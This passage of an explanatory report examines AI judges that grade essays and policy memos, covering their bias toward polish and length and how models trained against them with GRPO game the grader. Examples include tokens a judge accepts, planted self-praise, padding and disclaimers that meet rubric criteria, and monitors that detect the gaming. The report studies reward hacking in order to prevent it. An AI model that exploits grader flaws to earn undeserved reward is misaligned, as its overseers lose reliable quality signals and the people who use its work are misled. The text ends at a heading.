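British universities sort marks out of 100 into five bands, from a first (70 or more) down to a fail (below 40). The models' combined marks fell in the same band as the examiners' for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. The average gap was 5.2 marks at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan.

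The models marked Manchester Metropolitan's essays less accurately than Cambridge's. When the first results came out, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that the researchers suspected this was because the range of grades was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. The full analysis shows that the range of grades explains only about an eighth of the difference in error. Even among essays with similar grades, the models were less accurate on Manchester Metropolitan's, and nobody knows why. A developer who has checked an AI judge on transport memos therefore has little assurance that it will mark housing memos accurately.

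The models' marks clustered towards the middle. They gave essays below 50 about 12 marks more than the examiners did, and firsts about 12 fewer. When the examiners' marks for two essays differed by 10, the models' marks differed by about 3 or less.

Some shrinkage would happen with a second human examiner too, because an unusually high mark is often partly luck. If two examiners' marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, an essay that one marks 10 above average will get about 7 above average from the other. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers in psychology, so a 10-mark difference should shrink to about 5 to 9 marks. The models shrank it further, and at every university their marks were less spread out than the examiners'.

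If the judge shrank all the gaps between marks by the same proportion, GRPO would undo this when it rescales the marks. But if the judge gives only 3 extra marks for better analysis that would earn 10 from an examiner, an answer with weaker analysis whose longer sentences add 3 marks can score just as high.

To test how sensitive the marks were to style, the researchers measured 33 features of each essay, such as length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. These features, together with the university, accounted for 38.5% of the variation in the average of three models' marks, compared with 11.1% for the examiners' marks. Averaging removes some noise and so inflates the first figure, but it was still 32 to 37% for each model separately.

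The University of Cambridge reported that the models, unlike human examiners, were oversensitive to linguistic features. In the later analysis, however, the examiners' marks also rose with some of these features. A one-unit increase on the researchers' scale for length and density of information was associated with 0.98 more marks from the examiners and 0.84 more from the models. For vocabulary, the figures were 0.58 and 0.73. Sentence complexity was the only feature associated with higher marks from the models (0.34) but almost no change in the examiners' marks (0.01).

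In absolute terms, the models and examiners gave similar credit for length and vocabulary. The main difference is that the examiners' marks varied much more for reasons that word counts don't capture. Some of the credit for length is presumably deserved, since a longer essay can cover more.

Combining the models didn't help, because their marks were more like one another's than like the examiners'. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the examiners worst.

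Showing the models the full rubric didn't improve any of them either, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. Rubrics helped in the medical research, but a university's rubric describes good essays in general, so it is closer to the generic criteria that did badly there than to the economist's list.

### Whether experts see through polish

The Cambridge essays each had a single agreed mark, so the researchers couldn't measure how much two examiners would have differed. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) could, because two examiners had marked every script. GCSEs are exams that pupils in England take at about 16. On English essays, the models agreed with an examiner more closely than the two examiners agreed with each other. However, there were only eight questions, and the agreement could also arise because examiners and models both reward fluent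 prose.

To test whether experts are swayed by polish, researchers have to show them polished work without saying where it came from. Adams and colleagues did this with American police reports, giving 80 of them to 92 senior officers, who had spent an average of 22 years approving such reports. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports, officers had drafted 20 of the 80 reports with Axon's tool Draft One.

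The AI-assisted reports used more complex language and were harder to read. The reviewers couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted, and didn't rate those reports better overall. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. They approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

The finding on accuracy is weaker than it looks. Its p-value was 0.038, but the reviewers rated six qualities. If those ratings were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme by luck would be about one in five. The reviewers also hadn't witnessed the incidents, so they were rating how accurate the reports seemed. Still, the reports evidently didn't get higher marks for their extra complexity.

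Axon's own study was more favorable to the company, but mostly on style. Axon's *Draft One* overview says that 24 experts rated AI-assisted reports higher on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

The readers in Keenan and colleagues' experiment are closer to the audience for a policy memo. The researchers worked in CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, and recruited 366 people in 11 countries, most of them with master's degrees. Each read a blog post that either a researcher or ChatGPT-4 had written about a study of food systems, and half were told the wrong author.

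Readers who thought a person had written the AI's post rated it 5 to 6% lower than a researcher's post. The penalty disappeared when readers knew an AI had written it. Both effects are small and only marginally significant. The AI's posts were about two school grades simpler than the researchers', but readers who didn't know their origin found them harder to understand. These readers also gave the AI's posts lower marks for visual presentation, even though every post had the same layout. This looks like the halo effect, which AI judges show too.

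Polish may sway less experienced readers more. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT department. The proposal had two planted flaws. It had no plan for getting staff to use the new help pages, and it measured success by visits to those pages instead of by a fall in requests. When an AI polished the proposal, readers were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. Managers and readers over 45 were largely unaffected, and labelling the proposal an early draft removed almost all the effect.

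This is a company's research on one document, and its summary gives only relative falls. A 22% fall could mean a drop from 90% of readers to 70%, or from 9% to 7%. But planting flaws and then varying the polish is a good design, because it separates readers' taste in prose from their ability to find mistakes.

Expertise doesn't remove the preference for length. In the contract law study, professors were more likely to choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers. An economist who checks her AI judge only against other economists could miss a bias that the judge shares with them.

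### A four-version test for memos

A developer could adapt the planted-flaw design to test a memo judge. The economist starts with a sound memo and writes a flawed version that presents a before-and-after change in traffic as the effect of the toll. An editor then produces a plain and a polished version of each. With 30 memos, this makes 120 texts for the judge to mark separately. Suppose the average marks out of 100 are:

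| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound analysis** | 70 | 78 |
| **Flawed analysis** | 62 | 73 |

Sound analysis adds 8 marks in plain prose and 5 in polished prose, an average of 6.5. Polish adds 8 marks to a sound memo and 11 to a flawed one, an average of 9.5. This judge therefore gives more credit for polish than for avoiding the flaw, and polish also reduces the penalty for the flaw.

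If these were four drafts in one GRPO group, the polished but flawed memo would have an advantage of 0.39, and the plain but sound one would have −0.13. Training would make the flawed analysis more likely and the sound analysis less likely.

Some credit for clear writing is fair, so economists should mark the same texts to provide a baseline. If they add 3 marks for polish and 20 for sound analysis, their ratio of style to substance is 0.15, compared with 1.46 for the judge. The ratio is a better comparison than the raw marks because the judge's marks may cluster near the middle of the scale.

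It is hard to polish a memo without also improving its substance. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) recommends changing as little as possible apart from the feature under test. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked their rewrites with automatic measures of similarity in meaning, technical vocabulary and factual consistency. The meaning scores were all above 0.99 out of 1, even for the heavily hedged versions, so such a score could easily miss a change from "followed the toll" to "resulted from the toll". For 30 memos, a person could compare the claims one by one. The model that judges the memos should not also edit them, or the test will mix the effect of polish with the judge's bias toward its own writing.

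Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They had a model write 600 research ideas in 15 versions each, including some with grander language, some with the substance removed, and some with confident prose around faulty logic. Judges gave the sounder of two versions a higher mark only 50% of the time. Because ties counted as failures, this is slightly better than chance, but it is still a poor basis for a reward.

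### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction adjusts the mark for length. If adding 100 words of repetition to a memo raises its mark by half a point, a draft 400 words longer than its group's average loses 2 points. The developer should estimate this rate from padded copies of the same memo, because a rate estimated from ordinary memos would also penalise the longer ones for covering more.

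Adjusting marks for length is easy, but it treats a draft that repeats itself the same as one that uses 400 words to work out who would lose. Franzone and colleagues' legal grader gained 20 points after they evened out the length and structure of its training answers, which is the best sign of how much length can matter. They changed the grader's training rather than adjusting its marks afterwards, so an adjustment might achieve less.

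Another approach is to correct a judge's tendency to mark harshly or squeeze marks into a narrow range. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends estimating a judge's systematic errors from a small set of essays that people have marked. Corsi and colleagues tried this with 153 essays. Adding 3.9 to all of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the examiners' spread raised the error to 7.6, because it stretched Claude's mistakes as well. These corrections could help a city that sets a pass mark, but they would make little difference to training with GRPO, which rescales the marks anyway.

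Telling the judge about its bias has had mixed results. In the Cambridge study, warning models against bunching their marks improved none of them and made Claude slightly worse. Ji and colleagues had more success using a separate model to describe each text's style to the judge and instruct it on what to disregard. The judge then preferred the sounder version 76% of the time, up from 50%. When the weaker version had the more persuasive prose, the figure rose from 55% to 90%.

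Oddly, the judge did better when the weak version was more persuasive. The two sets of pairs differ, but the extra model may have led the judge to mark down grand language wherever it appeared. That would improve its results on this test but lower the mark of a sound, well-written memo. Style alone still changed marks by 0.50 on average, down only slightly from 0.57.

A developer could instead have a model rewrite every draft in the same plain style before grading. This should remove differences in headings, vocabulary and tone all at once, but it adds a long model call for every draft, or 320,000 calls for a training run the size of the medical one. The rewriting model may also repair a muddled argument or delete a hedge that mattered. The economist can check for this with her four versions. After rewriting, the plain and polished versions should get nearly the same marks, and the gap between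 the sound and flawed versions should be at least as large as before. If that gap shrinks, the rewriting model is probably fixing the flaws.

The most thorough option is to extract the memo's claims and check each one against its source, away from the surrounding prose, so that headings and sentence length have little chance to affect the verdict. But a memo with 40 claims needs 40 checks, which would come to 12.8 million over the same training run. The judge also still has to read the whole memo to decide whether the claims add up to a good argument. A developer could save money by checking claims only in the highest-scoring drafts, since training reinforces those.

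The economist should repeat the four-version test with drafts from late in training, whichever correction she chooses. Training tends to amplify any remaining style bias, and by then the model may have learned a kind of polish that her editor never thought of.

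## Gaming the judge: how training exploits grading errors

A memo can earn an undeserved mark through polish, and a model in training will come across other ways. The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on how the developer uses the marks. The answers in a benchmark are fixed, so misgrading a few of them only moves the average slightly. In training, the marks influence what the model writes next, so if the judge is too generous to one kind of memo, GRPO makes that kind more common and the judge repeats its mistake more often.

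Suppose the judge gives a memo credit for comparing three options whenever it lists them in a table, even if it never compares them. If one draft in 100 has such a table but no comparison, the mistake lowers the judge's accuracy on that criterion by one percentage point, and a developer who tests the judge on ordinary drafts may never notice. If half the drafts are like this late in training, the judge is wrong about half of them. Its accuracy on early drafts no longer predicts its accuracy on late ones, even though the judge hasn't changed.

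Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) demonstrated the problem using reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model took the place of human evaluators and supplied each answer's true score. As they trained a model against a smaller reward model, the smaller model's scores kept rising, while the true scores rose and then fell.

### The mistakes that training finds first

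Two judges can be equally accurate on ordinary answers but differ on the bad ones that training might find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested several versions of a grader for questions about images. On ordinary answers, every version graded about 95% of criteria correctly. On answers designed to fool the grader, the version that only extracted a value for a program to check gave undeserved credit in 18.0% of its verdicts. The version without the program did so in 21.2%, although it had been the most accurate on ordinary answers by a fraction of a point.

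A judge's mistake also does no harm in training unless the model writes the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = share of the model's answers with a flaw × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose 10% of the model's memos contain an unsupported causal claim, and the judge misses it in a fifth of them. The judge then misses this flaw in 2% of all memos, or about five in a batch of 256. Suppose also that 0.5% of the memos cite an invented survey, and the judge misses it in 90% of them. That is 0.45% of all memos, or about one per batch. Training would probably exploit the causal claims first, even though the judge is much better at catching them than at catching invented surveys.

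Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their judges compared each answer with the known solution, but some also accepted nonsense, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit such a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only six.

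A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would learn to exploit it. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

The small model produced these flaws in only 19 of 174,760 answers on its own, so the researchers added them to its earlier training. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which flaw a model exploits first, but not about how often gaming happens naturally.

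All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and the way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why. If the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, compared with about 0.58 for each accepted answer if it accepts six. An undeserved pass therefore gets the largest advantage on problems that the model rarely solves. A rubric gives partial marks, which probably weakens this effect, but something similar could happen with a criterion that nearly every memo fails.

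### Measuring gaming with a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges' naturally occurring grading mistakes. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B, using 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers at intervals, but its grades never affected the reward.

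Before training, the researchers compared the judges with the panel's majority verdict. They also compared them with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the criteria that experts passed and those they failed:

| | GPT-4o-mini: medicine / science | GPT-OSS-120B: medicine / science |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the panel | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
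| Verdicts that give undeserved credit, according to the panel | 10.3% / 19.8% | 4.8% / 5.5% |
| Score against human experts | 76.3 / 74.5 | 80.2 / 80.1 |

The panel's members scored between 79 and 82 against the experts, about the same as the strong judge. The weak judge scored about 4 to 6 points lower than the strong one. A developer who saw only those scores might reasonably choose the weak judge because it is much cheaper.

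To track gaming, the researchers compared checkpoints, copies of the model saved every 25 training steps. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

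Suppose the judge at first credits the congestion-charge memo only with a clear recommendation. At the next checkpoint it also credits the traffic and revenue estimate (4 points), the comparison of options (3) and the account of who loses (3). If all three panel members reject the comparison and accept the rest, 3 of the 10 newly credited points are undeserved, and the exploitation rate is 30%. If even one member accepts the comparison, the rate is zero. The measure is deliberately cautious, since it counts a credit as undeserved only when the whole panel rejects it.

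| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stays between 15% and 21% | stays between 19% and 28% |

Part of the high starting level is probably noise. If a judge grades inconsistently on drafts that fail a criterion, some of its wrong passes will be new at each checkpoint even if the model has learned nothing. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of gaming. It could partly reflect fewer real improvements late in training, but the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so the weak judge must have been giving more and more undeserved credit.

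HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result. With the weak judge, the medical model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score ended near its peak.

Training a larger model didn't prevent the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

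### Three ways to get undeserved credit

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit but the whole panel refused it, and sorted them into three types of error. Each type could easily occur with the economist's rubric.

In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, it might pass a memo that meets only half of the economist's original demand for a sourced estimate of traffic and revenue. It might also accept two options when the criterion asks for three, though such errors were much rarer.

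In another 35%, the judge treated an implied point as if the answer had stated it. For example, if a memo states that every driver will pay $9 a day, a judge could infer that low-paid drivers would struggle most and credit the memo with identifying who would lose, although it never mentions low-paid drivers. A judge might also pass a recommendation that lacks the reason the criterion requires, because the judge can supply one itself.

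In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted text that was only related to what the rubric asked for. It might credit a memo for a section headed "Revenue" that discusses how cities spend toll income but gives no estimate. Or it might accept a figure for the fall in traffic when the economist had asked for the effect on congestion, although the two diverged in London.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The judges already had instructions to fail a criterion if an answer missed any part of it, so repeating this probably wouldn't help much. Splitting her criteria would prevent the first error. Precise wording should reduce the other two. For example, a criterion could require "annual revenue in dollars" instead of a discussion of revenue.

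The proportions are approximate because GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the explanations of the errors and a smaller model sorted them. The same errors seem likely in policy work, since none depends on medical or scientific content, but nobody has measured how often they occur there.

### Planting a bias to watch it spread

When a judge's scores rise in ordinary training, a developer can't easily tell how much of the rise is real. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum:

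judge's score = quality + bias + noise

Random grading errors tend to average out, but a model can exploit a consistent bias by producing more of whatever feature the judge overrates. Gaming occurs when training raises the part of the score that comes from bias while quality stalls or falls.

The researchers built a test environment called CHERRL in which they know the bias because they planted it. An ordinary AI judge gives each answer a "clean" score, which stands in for quality. A second judge looks for one planted feature, and the answer gets a bonus of 0.5 if it has that feature. The features are particular words, phrases of blessing, a particular layout, and self-praise, in which the answer commends itself. (A bonus of 0.5 is large, since the researchers count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5.)

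They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with each planted bias on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. The model learned to game the reward in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the onset to the step at which the reward had moved clearly above the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers:

| Planted bias | Prompts | Odds ratio early in training | Onset of gaming |
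|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | step 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | step 116 |

The odds ratio shows whether a feature accompanies good work. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful answers contain self-praise (odds of 1 to 4) and a third of unsuccessful ones do (odds of 1 to 2), the odds ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

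On each set of prompts, the model exploited biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good work, training reinforces both, so the feature becomes more common and the model has more chances to earn the bonus for it. Self-praise appeared more often in worse answers, so the marks those answers lost worked against its bonus.

Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations. How common a feature is at the start probably matters too, as it did in the mathematics experiment. The researchers suspect that gaming didn't develop in two of the runs because the planted features were too rare for the model to discover in time.

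Citations in a policy memo usually accompany careful analysis. If the judge gives too much credit for them, a model might start adding irrelevant ones quite early in training. This would be hard to spot at first because more citations would look like better research.

Qwen3-4B took longest to exploit the self-praise bias, which did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with no planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. It scored 44.4 and 43.2 after training with the other two biases that it learned to exploit on those prompts.

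Another AI judge may not detect the damage. In the instruction-following runs, the model trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instructions that a program can check, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the model trained with the bias scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favours some of the habits this model had learned.

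### Stronger judges and narrower loopholes

The most obvious fix is a better training judge. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge cut undeserved credits to about a seventh and stopped the exploitation rate from rising, but the panel still rejected at least 15% of new credits. A strong judge can also be expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rubric Dropout* that their strong judge costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. They could afford it for periodic checks but not for grading every answer in training.

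A developer should also choose a judge that is accurate at catching the flaws the model tends to produce. Lyu and colleagues recommend measuring exposure before training. In their study, this took about 4,000 answers for each starting model and set of problems, or 5% of what a training run produces, plus a test of how often the judge accepts each flaw. The economist could do the same by counting unsupported causal claims and invented sources in a few hundred early memos, then checking how many the judge misses. But the method only covers flaws somebody has thought to list.

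In four further runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one of the flaws, and each time the model learned to exploit another. In three of the four runs, exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit next.

Program checks help only where a criterion asks for a definite value. For example, the judge could copy the proposed toll from the memo, and a program could compare it with the figure in the city's brief. Yu and colleagues advise hiding the correct value from the model that does the copying. When their grader could see that value, its rate of undeserved credit on answers designed to fool it rose from 18.0% to 22.4%.

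### Knowing when to stop

If gaming grows during training, the developer can stop the run before the gaming does much harm. The training judge's scores don't show when to stop, since in every run by Mahmoud and colleagues they were highest at or very near the end. Grading every checkpoint with a panel of strong judges would work but is expensive.

The researchers propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the trained model and the rubrics. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

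gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are per token, which is a word or part of a word. If they are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. When the gap stops narrowing, the model has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

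In each of the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This works because the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. Even before training, the medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, which was higher than it ever scored without it in the weak-judge run. (If the economist already has a rubric for a particular memo, simply showing it to the model may therefore achieve more than training would.)

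Stopping early improved the panel's scores only slightly. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the checkpoint with the highest judge score had a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, depending on the size of the trained model. The checkpoint chosen by the gap was at most 0.13% below the best. The loss on HealthBench suggests that stopping early can help more than this, but it only limits the damage. The gap also doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out, and these omissions let answers get worse overall even under the strong judge.

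### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* instead ignores a different random selection of criteria at each step, usually 30 to 50% of them. It scores all drafts of one memo on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. If a memo earns undeserved credit for "compares three options" by listing them in a table, the table earns nothing on steps that leave out that criterion. A memo that is better on most criteria keeps its lead whichever ones remain.

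Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, grade them on other medical and scientific questions every 20 steps. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model:

| | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
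| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made little difference to the best score, but it reduced the later decline. It raised the late average by up to 7 points in science and, with a 4-billion-parameter model, by up to 3 points in medicine. But the smallest model gained nothing in medicine when training dropped half the criteria, and the larger model did slightly worse with 60% dropped than with the full rubric.

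Even with dropout, the science score fell by more than 16 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, 10 points higher than dropout's late average. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed, and it works better with a stopping signal than in place of one.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same table of options and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and drops them together. This further improved scores from the stronger judge in both subjects and at every model size, though they ran each condition only once.

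Dropout is a poor fit for the economist's rubric, which has only five criteria. Yang and colleagues always kept at least three, so under their rule she could drop at most two at a step. On some steps, dropout would also remove her only criterion against unsupported causal claims. She could exempt that criterion, but the model would then be graded on it at every step and could again learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes in applying it. Dropout probably also wouldn't help much with a bias that affects every criterion, such as a preference for confident prose.

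### Finding gaming in the training logs

A developer can also look for gaming in logs of the model's answers and their scores. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads these logs. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature the model is exploiting, counts how often the feature appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. The agent sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias.

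The best version detected gaming in all six runs and identified when it began to within 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the layout bias, whose start it placed 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the gaming in three of the six runs, probably because a self-praising answer looks harmless until one sees how common such answers have become.

This comparison included only runs in which gaming had occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, while a real judge has several. The agent doesn't fix the rubric, but the economist could use its explanation to decide which criterion to rewrite. She could also do a small version of the search herself by reading twenty memos from early in training and twenty from late, and noting what has become more common.

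### Checking the panel as well

None of these experiments trained a model to write policy memos, and the largest model trained had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. A more capable model might find subtler errors in the judge's grading, but it might also rely on them less because it could actually meet more of the criteria.

The three studies that trained on rubrics and tracked gaming usually used another AI judge as the reference for quality. This is a bigger problem for policy than for medicine, where Mahmoud and colleagues could at least compare their panel with experts. If the training judge and the whole panel accept a passing mention of the Bronx as fair treatment of its residents, that credit does not count as exploitation.

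The economist can test for this by grading a sample of newly credited criteria herself, including some that the panel accepted. Suppose the panel rejects 20 of 100 credits, and she agrees with those rejections but also rejects 20 of the 80 credits the panel accepted. The exploitation rate by her standard is then 40%, twice the panel's. If she had checked only the credits the panel rejected, she would have missed half of the undeserved ones.

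## Gaming the rubric: meeting every criterion with a worse memo

The economist could agree with every verdict the judge gives and still find the memos getting worse. In that case, the judge is applying her rubric correctly, and the problem is something the rubric leaves out. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, and neither would Rubric Dropout, which removes some criteria at each step but doesn't add any.

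### Deleting one penalty

If the economist had forgotten her 5-point penalty for unsupported causal claims, 13 points would be on offer instead of 18, and her four drafts would have fared differently:

| | Reward with the penalty | Advantage | Reward without it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 13/18 | −0.48 | 13/13 | 0.87 |
| Draft B | 15/18 | 0.29 | 10/13 | −0.17 |
| Draft C | 11/18 | −1.26 | 6/13 | −1.57 |
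| Draft D | 18/18 | 1.45 | 13/13 | 0.87 |

Draft A makes the unsupported claim and Draft D doesn't, but they now tie, so training reinforces both equally. Draft B makes no such claim and only omits the losers, yet training now makes it slightly less likely.

The tie may not last, because an unsupported claim can make other criteria easier to meet. A draft stating that the toll will cut traffic by a tenth has clearly given an estimate. A more careful draft might explain that figures from other cities don't transfer well, and so lose the 4 points for an estimate. Without the penalty, training would favour the careless draft.

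### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model they had trained with their strong judge. The three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The winners differed on 72% of the 432 prompts where both comparisons produced one.

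Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. The untrained model also did better in the other three runs. With the strong judge in training instead of the weak one, overall quality fell less than half as much in medicine and about a fifth as much in science. Grading errors therefore seem to have caused much but not all of the decline.

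Judges without a rubric have their own biases, and the instructions probably added one here. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained model's answers were close to that kind of list. Judges without a rubric can also be biased the other way, as one was when it preferred the self-praising model of Wang and colleagues. The medical experiment is better evidence that the two ways of judging conflict than of which one is right, because no doctors compared the answers.

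The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers, because the scale counted errors. An answer with one or two mistakes got about a 5, and one with three or four got about a 3. An answer three times as long will usually contain more mistakes even if the same share of its claims are wrong. The researchers' other measurements fit this explanation. As the model met more presence criteria, its answers to a given question tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The extra errors are still a problem for a city official, who can't tell which claims are wrong.

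### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused the decline by rewarding what an answer includes far more than what it avoids. A language model sorted their 12,956 medical criteria by type, and presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight:

| What the criterion rewards | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
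| Listing several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Stating a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Including a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Being correct throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The model improved most on disclaimers, which it can add to almost any answer without knowing more medicine. On criteria about facts, it improved more at mentioning a topic than at stating something specific about it. It also became slightly worse at avoiding particular faults.

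This evidence is correlational, as the researchers say. They didn't train a second model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline went away. The closest evidence to such a test points the other way. RubricHub, the source of these rubrics, had dropped negative criteria partly because its model scored higher on HealthBench without them. But presence criteria make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so a model that learned to include more would do well there even if its answers were no better overall.

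On HealthBench questions, the judges also preferred the untrained model's answers when they had no rubric, but by much less (0.24 points overall). Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's better balance of criteria. That can't explain these ratings, because the judges didn't see HealthBench's criteria and the model had trained on RubricHub's. The questions may have given the model less opportunity to pad its answers.

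### Why faults are harder to list than virtues

An expert can list the virtues of a memo by picturing a good one, which has a limited number of parts. Faults are harder to list because they depend on drafts that nobody has written yet. The economist thought of unsupported causal claims because she had seen them before, but she had no reason to think of a scheme with forty toll rates until a model proposed one.

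Faults also take more work to check for. A judge can confirm that a memo names a revenue figure by finding one sentence, but to confirm that nothing in the memo is misleading, it has to check every sentence and be able to identify what would mislead a reader. A general ban on misleading statements covers every fault in principle, but the judge still needs the expertise to identify them.

Even a carefully written ban on one unfounded claim can let through the opposite claim. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that press for a firm conclusion the evidence can't support, and listed the claims that an honest answer must avoid. For a question about vitamin D and mortality, their first list allowed the answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality. The evidence was insufficient to support either that answer or its opposite, so they had to extend the list. Similarly,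 if an economist's rubric penalised only the claim that New York's toll cleaned the air, a memo could say without penalty that the toll has no effect on air quality, when the city's health department had only failed to detect one.

### Faults to look for in a memo

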